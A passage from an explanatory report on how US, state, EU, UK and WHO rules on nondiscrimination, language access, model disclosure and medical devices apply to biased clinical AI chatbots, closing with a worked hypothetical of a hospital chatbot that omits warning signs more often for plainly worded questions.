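- They must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify uses of tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those traits.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

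The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. A decision support tool is anything, automated or not, that a covered organization uses to support clinical decisions. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), the final rule and its official explanation, confirms that this includes AI, whether it assists a clinician or acts on its own. The definition also covers paper flowcharts and insurers' tools for deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes tools for billing, scheduling and managing supplies if they don't affect clinical decisions.

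In a January 2025 letter to health organizations, HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), OCR used the race-adjusted kidney formula as an example of how the duties work together. The formula has an input for race, so a hospital that uses it should identify it. The hospital must then make reasonable efforts to ensure that selecting "Black" does not keep a patient from getting a referral or a place on the transplant list. The simplest way is to switch to the formula without race.

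What counts as reasonable depends on the organization. OCR would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice. It may also consider what was publicly known about the tool, what the developer had disclosed, whether the organization had customized the tool, and whether the organization had a process for evaluating its tools. The letter recommends measures such as asking vendors about inputs, letting staff override a tool's decisions, and auditing its performance in real use.

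In one suggested test, similar to the paired-prompt design, an organization could check whether a tool's output varies with the patient's recorded race, sex or age before using it. OCR adds that race deserves more scrutiny than age, because age more often has a clinical purpose. This leaves room for warranted differences, such as advice that depends on age.

The letter is guidance, not law, and OCR issued it ten days before a change of administration, so the current leadership may interpret "reasonable efforts" less strictly. The regulation is binding, but OCR judges each complaint on its facts. Its main precedent for policing a decision tool did not involve AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, OCR investigated state guidelines for rationing care after complaints that they discriminated against disabled and older people, and six states revised theirs.

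### Why the identification duty fits language models badly

The duty to identify tools suits a formula that has an input field for race. A language model has no such field, but it can still infer a trait such as race from the wording of a message.

The tool arguably has inputs that measure protected traits if the hospital's system passes it a patient record with fields for age, sex and race. If the patient just types a question, the only cues to those traits may be indirect. HHS explained in its final rule that Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by proxy, meaning through a variable that stands in for a protected trait. But because so many variables can act as proxies, the rule does not require organizations to identify every tool that uses them. DLA Piper notes that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which the law firm considers the source of much of the bias in health care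 AI.

A hospital could therefore fulfill the identification duty without ever examining a chatbot whose answers vary with dialect. The ban on discrimination would still apply to the chatbot, but nobody would be checking for violations.

If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses protected traits, or knows or should know that the tool could cause discrimination, HHS expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer. HHS lists peer-reviewed articles, professional associations and news reports as ways to learn of a risk. By that standard, any large hospital that uses a clinical language model arguably should know of the risk from the published experiments on race and sex in such models. The argument is weaker when the studies tested a different model from the hospital's, since the effects vary so much between models.

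Patients are unlikely to find out for themselves that they received worse advice. Many commenters wanted HHS to make organizations tell patients which tools they use. The department declined, citing the cost and how often tools change, but called disclosure a best practice. Even patients who know that a chatbot wrote their answer cannot tell whether someone else would have received a better one, because they see only their own.

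### Language access and machine translation

Covered organizations must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to their programs, and the language help they provide must be free, accurate and timely. They may not rely on a patient's young child to interpret, except temporarily in an emergency.

eCFR also has a rule about machine translation, in section 92.201(c)(3). A qualified human translator must review the translation in any of these situations:

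- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would usually meet more than one of these conditions, so if a hospital uses a language model to translate them from English into Spanish, a translator has to check the result, however good the model is.

It is less clear whether the review rule applies when a patient writes to a chatbot in Spanish and it replies in Spanish. The regulation defines machine translation as automated, text-based translation between languages. A model that composes its answer directly in Spanish has no English original for a translator to compare with the reply, so the rule may not apply. But the reply serves the same purpose as a translation, and exempting it would leave patients with less protection in a live conversation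 than in a leaflet. The general duty of meaningful access applies either way. OCR must give substantial weight to how important the communication is to the patient when it judges whether an organization has met that duty, and advice on when to return to the emergency department is among the most important.

No translator can review a live reply before the patient reads it. A hospital could have translators approve a fixed set of answers about warning signs, or it could pass urgent conversations to a qualified interpreter or bilingual clinician.

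### The ruling on gender identity

The 2024 regulation defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal district court in Mississippi ruled on October 22, 2025 that HHS had exceeded its authority in doing so. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the court vacated, or cancelled, the relevant provisions only to the extent that they extended the ban to gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it could not and would not enforce the vacated parts.

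The court left the rest of the regulation in place, including the sections on decision tools and language access and the clauses on sexual orientation, pregnancy and intersex traits. For AI, the ruling matters most for gaps that affect transgender patients, such as the extra mental health referrals in the experiment by Levartovsky and colleagues. OCR can no longer treat such a result as discrimination based on gender identity, but it could still examine the role of race.

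### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

The larger change of 2026 concerns unintended gaps. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. Suppose a hospital gives every patient the same chatbot, and the chatbot serves Black patients worse because of how they tend to phrase their questions. Even though the hospital intended no harm, a disparate-impact rule could make it liable for the unequal result unless it had a good enough justification.

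Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. For decades, HHS's Title VI regulations also banned methods of running a program that have a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. HHS removed that ban in July 2026, along with a provision that had let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from an association of aging-services providers, reports that the department did not invite public comment and that the change took effect immediately. The Department of Justice (2025) had already ended disparate-impact liability in its own Title VI regulations the previous December, under a presidential order.

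HHS gave two main reasons for the change. It argued that the old rule went too far because the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. It also argued that fear of liability had encouraged organizations to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. According to LeadingAge, the department also cited constitutional concerns, confusion and the cost of compliance. The National Health Law Program objected to the Justice Department's change in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, saying the protections had let communities challenge barriers that look neutral but cause harm. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses how the HHS rule could affect racial and ethnic health disparities.

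The critics' objection is especially strong for language models, because the models' errors are usually unintended. HHS's worry about racial balancing seems less relevant to most of the remedies researchers have tested. For example, an instruction to include every warning sign in every answer does not sort patients by race. The worry would apply if a developer adjusted a model's advice based on the patient's race until the groups' averages matched.

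Even under the old rule, few people could have sued, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. That left enforcement to federal agencies. HHS has now given up that role, so LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims against federally funded organizations effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

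HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, in deciding whether discrimination was intentional, but a disparity alone is unlikely to be enough. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not despite it. A hospital that knows its chatbot serves some patients worse, but keeps it because it is cheap, would probably not have a discriminatory purpose under that definition.

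A clinic that applies a formula with a multiplier for Black patients is openly treating people differently by race. A language model that changes its advice when its input includes the word "Black" can have a similar effect, but it is a harder case because nobody wrote a rule to do this and the hospital may not know it happens. It is unsettled whether a hospital that uses such a model is intentionally discriminating. The case against the hospital would be stronger if its own audit had found the effect.

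### What the change means for Section 1557

In July 2026, HHS removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI, but it also affects Section 1557. The Section 1557 regulation requires organizations to comply with the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, so that requirement no longer includes the ban.

For now, a complaint to OCR about an unintended racial gap in a chatbot's answers is unlikely to succeed. The complainant could argue that Congress gave Section 1557 its own standard, which a change to the Title VI regulations cannot narrow. A federal appeals court held in 2020, in a case that HHS cited in its 2024 rule, that Section 1557 takes only the protected grounds and enforcement mechanisms from the older civil rights laws. In addition, the specific prohibitions in the Section 1557 regulation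 do not limit its general ban on discrimination, and its section on decision tools contains a separate ban. But neither ban mentions effects, and an agency that has just rejected disparate impact for race probably won't revive it under Section 1557.

The July rule concerned only race, color and national origin. The Section 1557 regulation also incorporates HHS's separate regulations on disability and age, which have their own provisions on discriminatory effects.

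OCR still pursues cases of intentional discrimination. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced findings that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. Using invented patients to test a chatbot by race would be much less legally risky than giving real patients different advice because of their race. The tests do not treat any real patient differently, and the 2024 rule permits tools that identify and address disparities as long as their use is not itself discriminatory.

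### Information about how a tool works

To comply with the HHS rule on decision tools, hospitals must know what is in the tools they buy. In December 2023, HHS issued a companion rule, known as HTI-1, designed to help give them that information. It applies to developers of certified health software, mainly electronic record systems, which HHS (2023) said supported care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. A developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified system had to give users details about the tool, often called a "model card". These details could show whether the tool used race, sex or age as an input.

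Hospitals that bought a chatbot separately from their record system never had a right to a model card, and neither did patients using a consumer app.

In December 2025, HHS's health technology office (ONC) proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC doubted their clinical usefulness and wanted to match the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows this change taking effect on the final rule's effective date, with no transition period.

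HHS finalized HTI-5 in October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reports that the final rule kept most of the proposal's core objectives but significantly scaled back the planned overhaul. It is unclear from that description whether the rule kept the model cards. Either way, a hospital can write the disclosures it needs into its contracts, including test results for the languages and patient groups it serves.

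If model cards disappear, the duties on decision tools will remain but be harder to carry out. Liability could rise or fall. A hospital with less information has less reason to know of a problem, which helps its defense, but in its letter OCR treats asking the vendor as one of the reasonable efforts it can look for.

### Medical device law and state law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians, provided the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to treat such software more leniently when it gives a single recommendation. The statutory exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so a chatbot that tells patients what illness they have could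 still be a device. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use is harder to classify.

Device law focuses on whether a product is safe and effective, not on whether it serves everyone equally. Unequal performance can still matter, because a device that fails for part of its intended population may not be effective for them. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers of AI devices evaluate performance across demographic groups.

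Section 1557 does not override state laws that give people more protection. California prohibits discrimination in programs that receive state money, and its regulations cover practices with a discriminatory effect. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An unintended racial gap in a chatbot's advice could therefore expose a state-funded clinic to a claim in California but not under the Texas law.

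Other state laws deal with disclosure. Since 2025, California health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. The disclaimer tells patients where the advice came from but does not make an incomplete answer more complete.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the WHO

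The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a medical device that needs approval from an independent body, or if it triages emergency patients. Under the EU's medical device rules, which already apply, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such approval. A chatbot sold to advise patients about their symptoms would therefore usually be high-risk, while a general chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use might not be.

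Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must represent the people the system is meant to be used on, and the instructions must describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate. These duties are broader than those in Section 1557 in that the "specific groups" need not be groups that discrimination law protects, so a developer might have to consider people with low health literacy if they are among the intended users.

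The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start of these duties for emergency triage systems and August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027 for triage systems and August 2, 2028 for medical devices.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 still prohibits indirect discrimination, which American lawyers would call disparate impact. A service provider discriminates indirectly, even unintentionally, if a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The protected characteristics include race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation and gender reassignment, but not income or literacy.

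Public bodies must also consider in advance how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no proof that it was. The developer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. The same reasoning would apply to a National Health Service (NHS) hospital that bought a chatbot and relied on the vendor's assurances.

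In 2023, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, said that a language model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a device, while a general-purpose model with no medical claims is unlikely to be one. As in the United States, many people therefore get health advice from products that device law does not cover.

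The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to calling for the measurements that researchers have made. Its non-binding 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind chatbots, recommends that governments require independent audits once such models are widely used. The auditors should publish results broken down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

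### A hospital chatbot that omits warning signs

Suppose a US hospital that takes Medicare patients puts a chatbot on its portal to answer questions after discharge. The chatbot's only input is what patients type. The hospital audits it with paired prompts and finds that it leaves out an important warning sign in 5% of answers to technically worded questions and 20% of answers to plainly worded ones. These figures are invented, and the gap is much larger than the average effect of plain wording that Xu and colleagues measured.

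The hospital is a covered organization, and the chatbot is probably a decision support tool, since it advises patients when to seek care. If OCR decided otherwise, the general ban on discrimination would still apply. But plain wording is not a protected trait, so a patient could not win a complaint just by showing that people who write technically get better answers. The duty to identify risky tools may not apply, because the chatbot has no field that measures age, race or disability.

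The gap can still harm protected groups. Suppose that 30% of White patients and 50% of Black patients write plainly. Each group's overall rate of omissions is:

omission rate = share writing plainly × 20% + share writing technically × 5%

The rate is 9.5% for White patients (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%) and 12.5% for Black patients (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%). The chatbot creates this 3-point racial gap without any information about race, so a test that changed only the patient's stated race could show no difference. Before July 2026, OCR could have investigated the gap as disparate impact under Title VI. Now it would need evidence of intent, which an audit the hospital ran in good faith does not provide.

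Patients who write plainly because of an intellectual disability or limited English would have better claims. The hospital must take appropriate steps to communicate as effectively with a patient who has an intellectual disability as with patients without disabilities. It must also make reasonable changes to its practices when needed to avoid discriminating against her. A patient with limited English must get meaningful access, and the language help the hospital gives him must be accurate. Neither patient has to prove that the hospital meant to treat them worse.

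A patient who missed a warning sign and was injured could also sue for negligence under state law. A court would decide whether the hospital took reasonable care and whether the omission caused the injury, not whether someone else got a better answer. The audit would count against the hospital if the hospital had known about the omissions and done nothing. That could discourage hospitals from running audits, although failing to test the chatbot could also look careless.

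An NHS hospital in England with the same chatbot would face more legal risk over the racial gap, because indirect discrimination does not require intent. The hospital would have to justify using the chatbot, which would be difficult if a simple instruction could fix the problem. The bodies that plan and pay for local NHS care must also consider the need to reduce inequalities between patients in access and outcomes. That duty can cover inequalities linked to low literacy, which is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. In the EU, the supplier would probably need to have the chatbot approved as a medical device, and once the AI Act's duties apply, the supplier would have to consider whether its data represented patients who write plainly.

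The US hospital cannot easily limit a remedy to the patients the law protects, because the chatbot can't determine whether a plainly worded message comes from someone with a disability, someone with limited English or someone in a hurry. Guessing would bring back the problem of inferred identity. The safer course is to require the relevant warning signs in every answer. If that lowered omissions to 5% for plain questions too, the rate would be 5% for both Black and White patients without the hospital needing to know anyone's race.
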